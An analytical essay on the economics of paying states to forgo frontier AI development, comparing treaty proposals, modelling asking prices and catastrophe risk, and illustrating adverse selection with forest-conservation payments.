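# Why AI restraint is cheapest to buy from the states whose restraint matters least

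## What would be bought, and which states are near the frontier

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence centre on the same trade. A state promises not to build the most powerful AI systems, or to build them only within agreed limits, and in return the states that lead the field give it something it wants, such as money, computing power, military protection or use of their models. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, where most of the world's governments have accepted a similar bargain. Its appeal is that a government that doubts AI is dangerous may still sign if the terms are good enough.

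How good the terms have to be depends on who is signing. Suppose the leading powers offer two states the same contract, which provides cheap access to the best models and a yearly grant for digital infrastructure in exchange for a promise not to train such models at home and to let inspectors check. The first state has no large data centres, no AI laboratory and hardly any engineers who could staff one. It was never going to train such models, so it would sign quickly and collect the grant, but its promise would change little. The second state has put several billion dollars into a national programme, owns tens of thousands of specialised chips and employs people who have trained large models before. Signing would mean closing the programme and relying on foreigners for a technology that its ministers expect to decide the country's economic and military standing. This state's capabilities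 are the reason the leading powers made an offer at all, but it would refuse this contract, though it might accept a better one.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the training efforts that produce them. *Restraint* is a state's verifiable commitment not to build frontier AI outside agreed limits, and not to let anyone else build it on its territory. The second part matters because a company can train a model in a country it has no other connection to. An *inducement* is anything of value that other states offer in return for restraint, such as money, model access, computing power, technology or a security guarantee.

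A state's *frontier odds* are the probability that it would reach the AI frontier within the agreement's term if it tried. Because the odds assume an attempt, a rich country whose government has no interest in AI can have better odds than a poor one with an AI ministry and a published strategy. The *asking price* is the smallest inducement a state would accept for restraint. It tends to rise with frontier odds, since a state with better odds has more to give up, though estimating it takes some work.

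### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise not to hand them over or help anyone else acquire them. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five nuclear-armed states. The treaty has 191 parties, but that count alone doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have built a bomb.

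### Three proposals for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) takes its name and its model from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" address of December 1953, in which he used the American lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about spreading its benefits and containing its risks. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI the same way, by forming a coalition whose members regulate AI development at home for safety and commit to keep high-risk capabilities from spreading. The leading members would share the benefits of their AI with states that join. Joining states would give up the freedom to let developers work without safety rules, and O'Keefe treats the shared benefits as compensation for that burden.

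This restraint is lighter than the NPT's, because a member with a capable industry could go on building advanced systems under regulation. In a country with no AI developers, a law on frontier training would bind nobody, so it's not obvious what the compensation would be for.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveys three reasons for sharing AI's benefits. The first is economic growth in low- and middle-income countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning that countries should be able to shape AI as well as consume it. The third is geopolitical, because states that host the leading developers can use benefits to win partners and expand their markets, or make access conditional on compliance with safety protocols. The report also describes three kinds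 of benefits to share: resources for developing AI (computing power, data, talent and knowledge of methods), access to finished systems (through applications, programming interfaces or open models), and a share of the money (from company profits or tax revenue).

Under any of these motives, the leading states and their companies provide the benefits, and the recipients are mostly poorer countries. Only the geopolitical motive involves buying restraint, since programmes for growth or self-determination require nothing in return. Self-determination programmes even work against restraint, because their purpose is to help more countries develop their own AI. Computing power is probably among the most attractive things a leading state could offer, but it is also the main input to the frontier development that the recipient is supposed to renounce. A state that agrees to restraint in exchange for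 chips, and receives them without supervision, therefore ends up with a better chance of reaching the frontier.

Dennis and colleagues also warn that benefit sharing may be redundant, because markets spread software quickly. By the time of their report, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. This affects the price of restraint, because an inducement has to be something the state would not get anyway, and ordinary access to commercial models mostly does not qualify.

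*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed text, a full draft agreement with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that considers the development of superintelligent AI likely to end in human extinction. The agreement would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that make up training), slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, members would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen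 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into facilities open to monitoring. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

Unlike the NPT, the draft applies these limits to everyone. The United States and China would give up the most, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The two countries would also run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. Council members would fund the regular budget.

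That budget funds the coalition and its inspections, not payments to joiners. Joiners mainly get permission to have chips. The coalition presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members and denial for sales to outsiders. Chipmaking machines are harder to get, even for members. Each transfer needs the consensus of the council, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues call supervised ownership and use of chips a positive incentive to join, and they also mention security benefits. But much of the incentive is relief from a penalty that the coalition imposes on outsiders. The coalition can back that penalty with economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, action to disrupt a project that threatens to produce superintelligence.

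They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. In their commentary they are more guarded, writing that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if the agreement fits their security and economic interests. These are roughly the countries that resemble the second state in the example.

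### Who is near the frontier

Two *leading states*, the United States and China, are now at or close to the frontier. *Plausible entrants* are not there yet, but their odds of reaching it are high enough that an attempt could make sense. *Minor states* have negligible odds of reaching it, whatever their size or importance in other respects.

China's place among the leaders is fairly secure, but its distance from the United States depends on the measure. Scher and colleagues, using comparisons of national models from October 2025, estimated that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The gap in chips looks much wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should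 involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American export controls at the time, so his estimate calls for some caution. The two estimates can both be right, because Chinese developers have been able to buy some American chips under licence and rent others in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict both routes further, and if the restrictions work, the gap in models may start to widen towards the gap in chips. For bargaining, what matters is whether China believes it can catch up, and Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks it remains close enough to believe so.

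The middle group is much harder to identify. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities and might one day join the leaders. France has Mistral, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models. But pursuing the frontier doesn't show how close a company is to it, and January 2025 is a long time ago in this field. The Gulf states' claim rests more on data centres than on models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States keep building secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the American lead in computing power. Those safeguards would be unnecessary if neither country had any prospect of doing so. But a large cluster in a country may serve foreign tenants and run on chips that another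 government can cut off, in which case the host's own chance of reaching the frontier is lower than the amount of hardware would suggest.

Britain, Japan, South Korea or India could arguably be added to the list of plausible entrants because they have money and talent. Deciding which states belong is difficult. In Britain's case, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but is owned by an American company, and it is unclear how much of the laboratory would be available to a British national programme. A list of anywhere from three to ten states would be defensible.

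Part of the uncertainty can't be removed with better data, because a state's odds of reaching the frontier depend on how the agreement affects the leaders. While the United States and China race, the frontier that other states must reach keeps advancing. If only those two stopped, Scher and colleagues guess that the next closest actor would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years.

The longer an agreement lasts, the more states could become entrants. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Over five years that compounds to a factor of 243, so a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which sixteen H100s could do in three days. This calculation is crude, and it assumes that research continues somewhere at the historical pace,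 which the draft's ban on research is meant to prevent. Still, a minor state may not stay minor. A country with negligible odds of entering under a two-year agreement among racing powers may be a plausible entrant under a twenty-year halt.

For an agreement of a few years, though, the great majority of governments are in the minor group by any reasonable measure. Some of them still matter a great deal for other reasons. The Netherlands, for example, has influence over every country's AI programme, despite having none of its own, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips.

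### What governments have agreed so far

No public agreement pays any state to forgo frontier AI. Existing diplomacy is mostly between the two leading states and concerns accidents and misunderstandings.

At the first formal US-China talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security advisor at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when both governments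 were alarmed by the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which officials regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two governments also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. None of this limits what either country may build. Bessent said the next day that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

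A wider treaty has even less support in Washington. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, and its foreign ministry repeated that position after the September summit, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the day before Trump's speech that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue. Canada is on Dennis and colleagues' list of possible entrants. A government this worried about AI may ask for less in return for restraint than its chances of reaching the frontier would suggest, at least while that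 government is in office.

American proposals on chip exports come closest to buying restraint. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers urged Washington to sort countries into tiers and use access to chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Besides its conditions for the Gulf, CNAS proposed helping other countries get useful AI applications so that they would feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. That is in substance an inducement, and in the Gulf it would go to states with some prospect of entering frontier AI development. But the purpose is to protect the American lead, and the Gulf governments would remain free to build whatever they could with less computing power than the United States has.

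## What a state would ask, and what its restraint is worth

No government has published a price for giving up frontier AI, so any estimate has to start from what the state would lose by signing an agreement. Let *p* be the state's chance of reaching the frontier, and let *V* be how much more it would gain from reaching the frontier than from using other countries' AI. Trying to reach the frontier costs *I*, and complying with the agreement (passing laws, hosting inspectors, filing reports) costs *K*. The figures in the worked example are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. They matter only for how they rank the states, and some fairly modest changes to them overturn that ranking.

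*V* covers only what a country can't get by renting the best American model, such as the profits of ownership, a military edge, and safety from being cut off. A country whose banks, hospitals and armed forces can rent that model already has much of what frontier AI offers, so *V* can be far smaller than the total value of AI to the country. *V* rises when foreign supply looks unreliable.

### The price of a small chance

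Leaving aside *I* and *K* for the moment, a state that signs gives up a probability *p* of gaining *V*, so a government that cares only about expected value would accept *pV*. If *V* is $1 trillion for every state, a minor state with a 0.01% chance asks for $100 million, and a plausible entrant with a 5% chance asks for $50 billion. If there are 150 minor states and eight plausible entrants, the minor states cost $15 billion in total and the entrants $400 billion.

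The minor states' restraint has a low price, but it also averts few expected entrants. Twenty states with a 5% chance of entering each add up to one expected entrant. On that measure, the 150 minor states add up to 0.015 of an entrant and the eight plausible entrants to 0.4. Dividing cost by entrants averted gives $1 trillion per expected entrant for both groups. The figures match because a state that charges *pV* to remove a probability *p* always charges *V* per expected entrant. A low price therefore doesn't by itself make a state's restraint a good or bad bargain.

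A provider can meet a state's asking price with cash or with any package of inducements the state values at the same amount, and the package may cost the provider less.

### Who would try at all

Reaching the frontier takes a large investment, and a state that fails loses much of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a data centre costs roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. Epoch expected five American sites to reach about one gigawatt each during 2026, so one gigawatt is a low estimate of what a newcomer would have to invest. We set *I* at $30 billion and *K* at $10 million for a minor state. We ignore *K* for the entrants because it is negligible beside the other sums.

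A state now tries only if *pV* exceeds *I*. With *V* at $1 trillion, that requires odds above 3%. The asking price becomes:

asking price = max(*pV* − *I*, 0) + *K*

In words, the state wants whatever it expected to gain by trying, if anything, plus the cost of compliance.

A minor state would have to spend $30 billion on a chance worth $100 million, so none of them would try. Each would sign for $10 million, and buying all 150 signatures would cost $1.5 billion without changing the expected number of entrants. A plausible entrant would spend $30 billion on a chance worth $50 billion, so it would ask for the $20 billion difference. Paying all eight plausible entrants would cost $160 billion and reduce the expected number of entrants by 0.4, which is $400 billion per entrant averted. A plausible entrant asks 2,000 times as much as a minor state but is still better value, because the minor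 state would stay out without being paid.

The theory of nuclear bargaining contains the same condition. According to Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a state that finds a weapons programme too expensive will forgo it without concessions, while a state that can credibly threaten to build weapons can get concessions. The formula leaves out a third case, in which fear of a preventive attack keeps a state from building, again without concessions.

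Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a technology race in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft. Each period, a leader and a laggard both decide whether to continue research. When the near-term benefits of research are small, a laggard that falls far enough behind drops out even if the leader offers it nothing. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect.

The cost of averting one expected entrant among states that would try is *V* − *I*/*p*, which rises with the odds:

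| Frontier odds | Would the state try? | Asking price | Cost per expected entrant averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | No | $10 million | Nothing averted |
| 3.1% | Yes | $1 billion | $32 billion |
| 5% | Yes | $20 billion | $400 billion |
| 10% | Yes | $70 billion | $700 billion |
| 100% (a leading state) | Yes | $970 billion | $970 billion |

The best states to pay are those just above the threshold, which would try but don't expect to gain much by it. They are also very hard to identify. A state with odds of 2.9% looks almost the same as one with 3.1%, but paying the state at 2.9% averts nothing, because it wouldn't have tried anyway. Offering every state the same terms can't separate the two.

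### From programmes to global risk

Counting entrants leaves out the harm they might do. Let *h* be the chance that a frontier programme causes a global catastrophe. One state's programme then causes a catastrophe with probability *p·h* and fails to cause one with probability 1 − *p·h*. If the programmes are independent, the world escapes only when every one of them fails to cause a catastrophe, so the probabilities multiply:

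global risk = 1 − ∏(1 − *p·h*)

The symbol ∏ means the product over all the states that try. The two leading states have *p* = 1, since both already host developers of frontier models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). If *h* is 10% for every state, the two leaders alone produce a risk of 19%, and the eight entrants raise it to about 22.2%.

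Removing one entrant lowers the risk by about 0.39 percentage points, removing all eight lowers it by 3.2, and removing one leading state lowers it by 8.6. This fits the view of Scher and colleagues that the United States and China are "the primary actors whose participation is key to any AI agreement". At the asking prices in the table, the entrants' restraint costs about $50 billion per percentage point and a leading state's about $112 billion, but removing all eight entrants lowers the risk by less than half as much as removing one leader. The leaders' restraint is also more likely to come from a deal between them than from payments.

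If both leaders stopped and nothing else changed, the remaining risk would be 3.9%, all of it from the entrants, and removing one entrant would cut it by 0.48 percentage points. But the frontier would be easier to reach if it stopped moving. If each entrant's odds of reaching it rose to 20%, one entrant's restraint would be worth about 1.7 points, more than four times its value before the leaders stopped, and that entrant's asking price would rise from $20 billion to $170 billion.

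### What an attempt really costs

The ranking is most sensitive to *I*, the cost of trying. If *I* is below $50 billion, the eight entrants try, and their restraint is worth something. Above that, they stay out anyway, so their restraint is worth no more to the buyer than a minor state's, even though they have better engineers.

A full programme probably costs much more than $30 billion. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) puts the cost for a coalition of democracies at about $500 billion over four years. That includes $275–300 billion for around three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion to keep the support of voters and industries. Leicht warns that his hardware figures could be off by a lot, though he expects the order of magnitude to be right. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites expected capital spending of more than $700 billion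 in 2026 by five American companies, compared with scattered national projects "measured in the low billions". At a cost of $500 billion, a state that values the frontier at $1 trillion needs better than even odds of success to justify trying. None of the eight entrants has odds close to that, so paying them to hold back would not prevent any attempt.

Much smaller cost figures also circulate, but they mostly describe the final training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects that single runs for large frontier models will pass $1 billion by 2027. A state that already had the machines, staff and methods might face an extra cost of that order. Minor states still wouldn't try, because their chance is worth only $100 million. The entrants would try, and would ask for $49 billion each, or $980 billion per expected entrant, which is almost the same as if trying cost nothing. The same paper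 notes that older models become cheap to copy, so a determined state can always build last year's model, though that model would no longer be at the frontier.

The example also treats odds and spending as separate, but a government chooses how much to spend, and spending more improves its odds. Perhaps spending $30 billion gives it odds of 1% and spending $500 billion gives it 20%. If *V* is $1 trillion, both programmes cost more than their expected return. The larger one makes sense only if *V* is above $2.5 trillion.

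Leicht's essay gives a reason to think *V* could be that high. He is responding to what he describes as the US government's use of export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model. The government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, but it also cut off allies. He argues that if frontier systems are decisive and American supply is this unreliable, a reasonable country would want its own at almost any price. Forethought, a research organisation, is more hopeful about dependence. It suggests that access to other countries' frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant, because AI companies may not capture most of the value their systems create. If that's right, *V* may be well under $1 trillion. Below $600 billion, even a $30 billion attempt isn't worthwhile at 5% odds, and dependable access would keep the eight out without their promising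 anything in return.

Leicht himself doubts that governments will fund his project. Quite possibly, no single state outside the two leaders would make a serious attempt today. If so, the only restraint worth buying is the leaders' own.

States could also pool their efforts. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies cannot overcome the barriers alone and proposes a partnership. Suppose eight states split Leicht's $500 billion equally, have joint odds of 25%, and each value success at $1 trillion. Each then expects a net gain of $187.5 billion, so buying out all eight would cost $1.5 trillion. But if the project would collapse without one essential member, the buyers need to pay only that member. They would spend $187.5 billion to remove a 25% chance of a new entrant, or $750 billion per expected entrant. Leicht expects Washington to try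 something like this, for instance by offering Britain data-centre investment and an exemption from export controls.

### Reasons to try other than winning

The formula leaves out anything a state gains from a failed attempt. In Stafford and Trager's model, each discovery on the way to the goal brings its own benefit, and if those benefits are large enough, a laggard keeps researching no matter how far behind it falls. Let *B* be whatever a programme yields even if it never reaches the frontier, including trained engineers, better public services, rent from the data centre and national prestige. With *B* included, a state tries if *pV* + *B* exceeds *I*.

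A minor state would find this condition hard to meet, because *B* would have to cover nearly the whole $30 billion. A state that could rent its machines to foreign companies might manage it. Suppose *B* exceeded *I* by $5 billion in every minor state. Each would then ask for about $5.1 billion. Minor states would no longer be cheap, and they would be terrible value, because the buyers would pay about $51 trillion per expected entrant.

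The remedy in Stafford and Trager's model is for the leader to share its less dangerous discoveries, so that the laggard gets much of *B* without a programme. But the leader has to be willing to share. In one of their numerical examples, the two sides agree only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard prefers to race. At three or more, the laggard would accept a deal, but the leader no longer thinks one is worthwhile, even though the laggard will keep racing. Sharing also works in some cases where payments don't. A laggard that receives only money falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay it, and a laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. A large upfront payment fails because the laggard can take it and keep racing.

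Prestige is harder to replace with shared technology, because a government that wants a national model may get little satisfaction from someone else's. Influence raises the price too. A government may expect to lose the race but think that a serious programme will get it a say in the rules. If it sees a 40% chance of gaining influence worth $100 billion, that adds $40 billion to the value of trying. A state with frontier odds of only 1% would then ask for $20 billion, the same as an entrant in the original example. Since its restraint averts only 0.01 of an entrant, the cost is $2 trillion per expected entrant. Such a state may well be unable to reach the frontier and still be expensive to keep out. (Whether it can threaten its way to an even higher payment is a question about bargaining.)

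### What the state believes

A state sets its price by its own estimate of its odds, but the benefit to the buyers depends on the real odds. If a government believes it has a 4% chance when the true figure is 0.1%, it would try, so it asks for $10 billion. At the true odds, the buyers pay $10 trillion per expected entrant. In theory, such overconfidence could make a minor state the worst purchase of all.

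Outsiders also get the odds wrong. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives the example of POSCO, a steelmaker that went against South Korea's comparative advantage. In 1981 the World Bank called it the most efficient steel producer in the world. The essay compares the doubts about POSCO with the way people now dismiss national model programmes in Japan, Germany and Saudi Arabia. One success is weak evidence of how often such projects succeed, and steelmaking, unlike AI, did not change every few months. Still, a buyer that relies on its own low estimate of a state's odds could be repeating the mistake of POSCO's doubters.

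Beliefs about danger matter at least as much. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats leaving an agreement as a trade-off between a better chance of winning and a higher risk of catastrophe. The simple asking price includes only the chance of winning. In the worked example, an entrant expects a net gain of $20 billion from trying and adds 0.39 percentage points to global risk. If it values its own loss from a catastrophe at more than about $5.1 trillion, roughly Germany's annual output, it won't try and needs no payment.

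The buyers face the same threshold, because paying $20 billion for 0.39 points is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would cost them more than $5.1 trillion. So a purchase makes sense when the buyers have more to lose than the seller, in their own view, or when they think catastrophe is more likely than the seller does. The first condition is easy to meet because the buyers are many countries and the seller is one. But an outcome anywhere near human extinction would cost any state more than $5.1 trillion, so an entrant that shared the buyers' estimate of *h* would generally stay out without being paid. The states that still have to be paid are mostly those that don't believe the buyers about the danger.

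*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), reaches a compatible result with a model of two states that can race or pause. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a mutual pause becomes each state's best choice once the states consider losing control bad enough. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Using 15% for *h* raises global risk in the worked example to 32% and the value of one entrant's restraint to 0.51 points, without changing the ranking. In some cases the model has a frightened leader pausing while a less frightened laggard races to overtake it. A plausible entrant facing two halted leaders would be in much the same position as the laggard.

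But fear doesn't always keep competitors out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest even though they expect to lose money after accounting for the risk. The argument depends on a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who comes later. It partly applies to an entrant here, because if both leaders carry on, the entrant faces a 19% risk whether or not it stays out. It applies less to a government with a 5% chance of winning than to a firm that is level with its rivals.

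### When one programme affects another

The risk formula assumes that each programme's chance of disaster is independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that nobody can control frontier AI and a 90% chance that everybody can. Total risk is then 10% as long as at least one leader continues. Neither paying all eight entrants for restraint nor stopping just one leader would reduce it. The entrants' restraint becomes valuable only after both leaders stop, when the risk from the eight would be about 3.4%.

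The truth is probably somewhere between the two cases. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists several routes to catastrophe besides a takeover by misaligned AI, including misuse, war to stop a rival from building AGI, and harms that accumulate gradually. Solving alignment would by itself remove only that takeover risk. Whether AI can be aligned may well have the same answer for every programme, but the risk of misuse depends on the government. If half of the 10% risk is common to all programmes and half is specific to each, removing one entrant is worth about 0.22 points, a little over half the original figure.

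A single *h* for all states probably understates the danger from newcomers. Roussel and colleagues note that a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides experimental evidence of this. An idealised game is weak evidence about governments, but the effect could be large. If *h* is 30% for entrants and 10% for leaders, removing one entrant is worth 1.1 points. Removing all eight is worth 9.2, more than the 8.0 from removing one leader, so their order reverses.

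An extra competitor can also make the others less careful. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled laboratories that share the danger of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, so a total of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%. A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if it lowers this total by at least 0.050 when there are two laboratories, 0.083 when there are three, and 0.106 when there are four. The threshold rises because each laboratory carries a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and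 81% with four or five.

Gan holds the total danger at a given pace fixed as laboratories are added, so the entire increase comes from faster racing. If a new state had the effect of Gan's third laboratory, a 5% chance of its arrival would add about 1.1 percentage points, nearly three times the figure from the independent formula. That comparison is rough because the probabilities depend on a scenario in which three laboratories at full speed face a 75% risk, and because all of Gan's laboratories are equally capable, which an entrant would not be. Four laboratories also already race as fast as the model allows, so a fifth adds nothing. The United States alone has several frontier developers, and if they are already racing at full speed, keeping another country out won't slow them.

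In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, and its rivals may slow down or speed up in response, depending on the size of the prize. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports that one country's restraint leaves it exposed to foreign progress, and that domestic rules to slow development can raise global risk. If one leader is removed while the other leader and the entrants carry on, some of them may take its place, so the 8.6 points from removing it are an upper estimate.

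### Promises made while they are cheap

The minor states could be good value if the agreement lasts long enough for some of them to become plausible entrants, though their odds are negligible now. Suppose each of the 150 has a 1% chance of becoming one before the agreement ends, and would then have a 5% chance of entering. Together they represent 0.075 expected entrants. At $10 million each, their signatures would cost $20 billion per expected entrant averted, one-twentieth of the price for the eight existing entrants. The 1% figure is surely too high for an agreement of two or three years, but it might be too low for one of twenty.

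The promise has to last, though. A state that signed for $10 million when it had no prospects would, once it became an entrant, expect to gain $20 billion by leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers in such an agreement would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Concern for reputation may not keep many states in the agreement when they could gain $20 billion by leaving, but the signatures cost so little that the buyers don't need many to stay. If only one in ten of these future entrants kept its promise, the buyers would pay $200 billion for each entrant they could expect to restrain, half of what existing entrants charge.

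## Why one offer to all attracts states with nothing to give up

The prices so far apply only if the buyers can pay each state its own asking price. A coalition that lets any state join on published terms can't do this, because it makes a *uniform offer*, the same inducement for every state that signs. If the eight plausible entrants want $20 billion each and the 150 minor states want $10 million each, a flat offer of $10 million attracts all the minor states and none of the entrants, so the buyers spend $1.5 billion and avert nothing.

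A flat offer of $20 billion per state persuades the potential entrants, but the minor states accept it too. Paying 158 states costs $3.16 trillion and reduces the expected number of entrants by 0.4, which works out to $7.9 trillion per entrant averted. That is about twenty times the cost of paying only the potential entrants, and $3 trillion of the money goes to states that would never have tried to enter.

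The states most likely to enter are the last to sign. Suppose one of the eight had a 10% chance of entering and so asked for $70 billion, turning down the $20 billion offer. To get its signature, the buyers would have to pay every signatory $70 billion. That would add about $7.9 trillion to the bill and reduce the expected number of entrants by a further 0.1, which works out to $79 trillion per expected entrant averted.

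A voluntary offer tends to attract those who give up least by accepting it, which economists call *adverse selection*. Here, those are the states that would have complied anyway. Economists use *additionality* for the part of the paid-for behaviour that would not have happened without the payment. In the worked example, additionality is zero at $10 million and 8 promises out of 158, or about 5%, at $20 billion.

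### Hidden odds and equal treatment

Buyers might make a uniform offer because they can't tell which states would try. A government knows its own plans, budget and staying power better than outsiders do, and once it is offered $20 billion it has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. Better information is therefore worth a lot of money. Suppose data on chips and power supplies let the buyers rule out 140 minor states but left ten they couldn't distinguish from the eight entrants. Paying all 18 would cost $360 billion, or $900 billion per expected entrant. That's more than double the cost with perfect information, but about a ninth of the cost of paying everyone.

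Buyers may have to make every state the same offer even if they know well enough how likely each one is to have something to give up. Governments insist on their formal equality in treaty negotiations, and a parliament may refuse to vote billions for a rich country with an AI programme while a poor one gets nothing. In that case, the buyers need permission to offer different states different terms, as some treaties do, rather than more information.

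For AI, making every state the same offer probably wastes more money than not knowing how likely each state is to try to train a frontier model. We don't need secret intelligence to tell that a country without a large data centre isn't about to train one. The odds are hard to judge only for the dozen or so states near the point where an attempt starts to make sense.

### Why owners who would not clear enrol first

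The best measurements of adverse selection in a comparable setting come from payments to keep tropical forests standing. Governments and companies make many of these payments under REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation), often by buying credits, each for an amount of carbon dioxide that clearing would have released. A credit is genuine only if someone would otherwise have cleared the trees, which nobody can observe. Sellers therefore measure their results against a *baseline*, an estimate of how much forest would have survived without the payment.

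van Benthem and Kerr (2011), in *Bigger Is Better*, modelled what happens when owners know more about their land than the buyer does. Each plot has a return *r*, which is what its owner would gain by clearing it. Without a payment, the owner clears if *r* is above zero. If the buyer offers a payment *p* for every plot left standing, the owner accepts if *r* is no higher than *p*. Only owners with returns between zero and *p* change their behaviour. Those with negative returns would have kept their trees anyway, so even a tiny payment is pure gain and they enrol first. As the payment rises, it attracts owners who would have made a little by clearing, and then owners who would have made more.

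In the paper's main example, returns from clearing a plot follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the payment is 0.5, equal to the environmental harm from clearing it. Of 100 plots, about 84 would keep their forest without any payment, 9 keep it because of the payment, and the owners of the other 7 clear regardless. A uniform payment therefore goes to 93 plots to save 9. The example has so many safe plots because most forest in the countries that matter is not under threat, at least in the short run.

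A buyer can cut this waste by estimating each owner's return and offering payment only to those who seem likely to clear. But because the estimates contain errors, the buyer will miss some owners who then clear and pay others who would never have cleared. The table shows the results when the typical error in the estimate is half as large as the natural spread in returns. The first row follows from the assumptions of the example, and the others come from van Benthem and Kerr's simulations.

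| Who gets paid | Plots saved per 100 | Share of payments that change nothing | Cost per plot saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every owner who keeps a plot standing | 9.2 | 90% | 5.1 |
| Owners of single plots that seem likely to be cleared | 5.3 | 45% | 0.91 |
| Owners of 10 plots, against a joint baseline | 6.6 | 27% | 0.68 |
| Owners of 100 plots, against a joint baseline | 9.0 | 2% | 0.51 |
| Only owners who would otherwise clear (perfect information) | 9.2 | 0% | 0.50 |

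Larger projects do better because the buyer's errors partly cancel. Someone who enrols 100 plots has to accept one baseline for all of them, so overestimates on some plots offset underestimates on others. The total error grows only with the square root of the number of plots, while the gain from taking part grows in proportion to the number, so almost every owner joins once projects are large enough. But the errors cancel this way only if they are independent. When van Benthem and Kerr gave neighbouring plots almost identical errors and returns (a correlation of 0.99), the wasted share for 100 plots rose from 2% to 38%.

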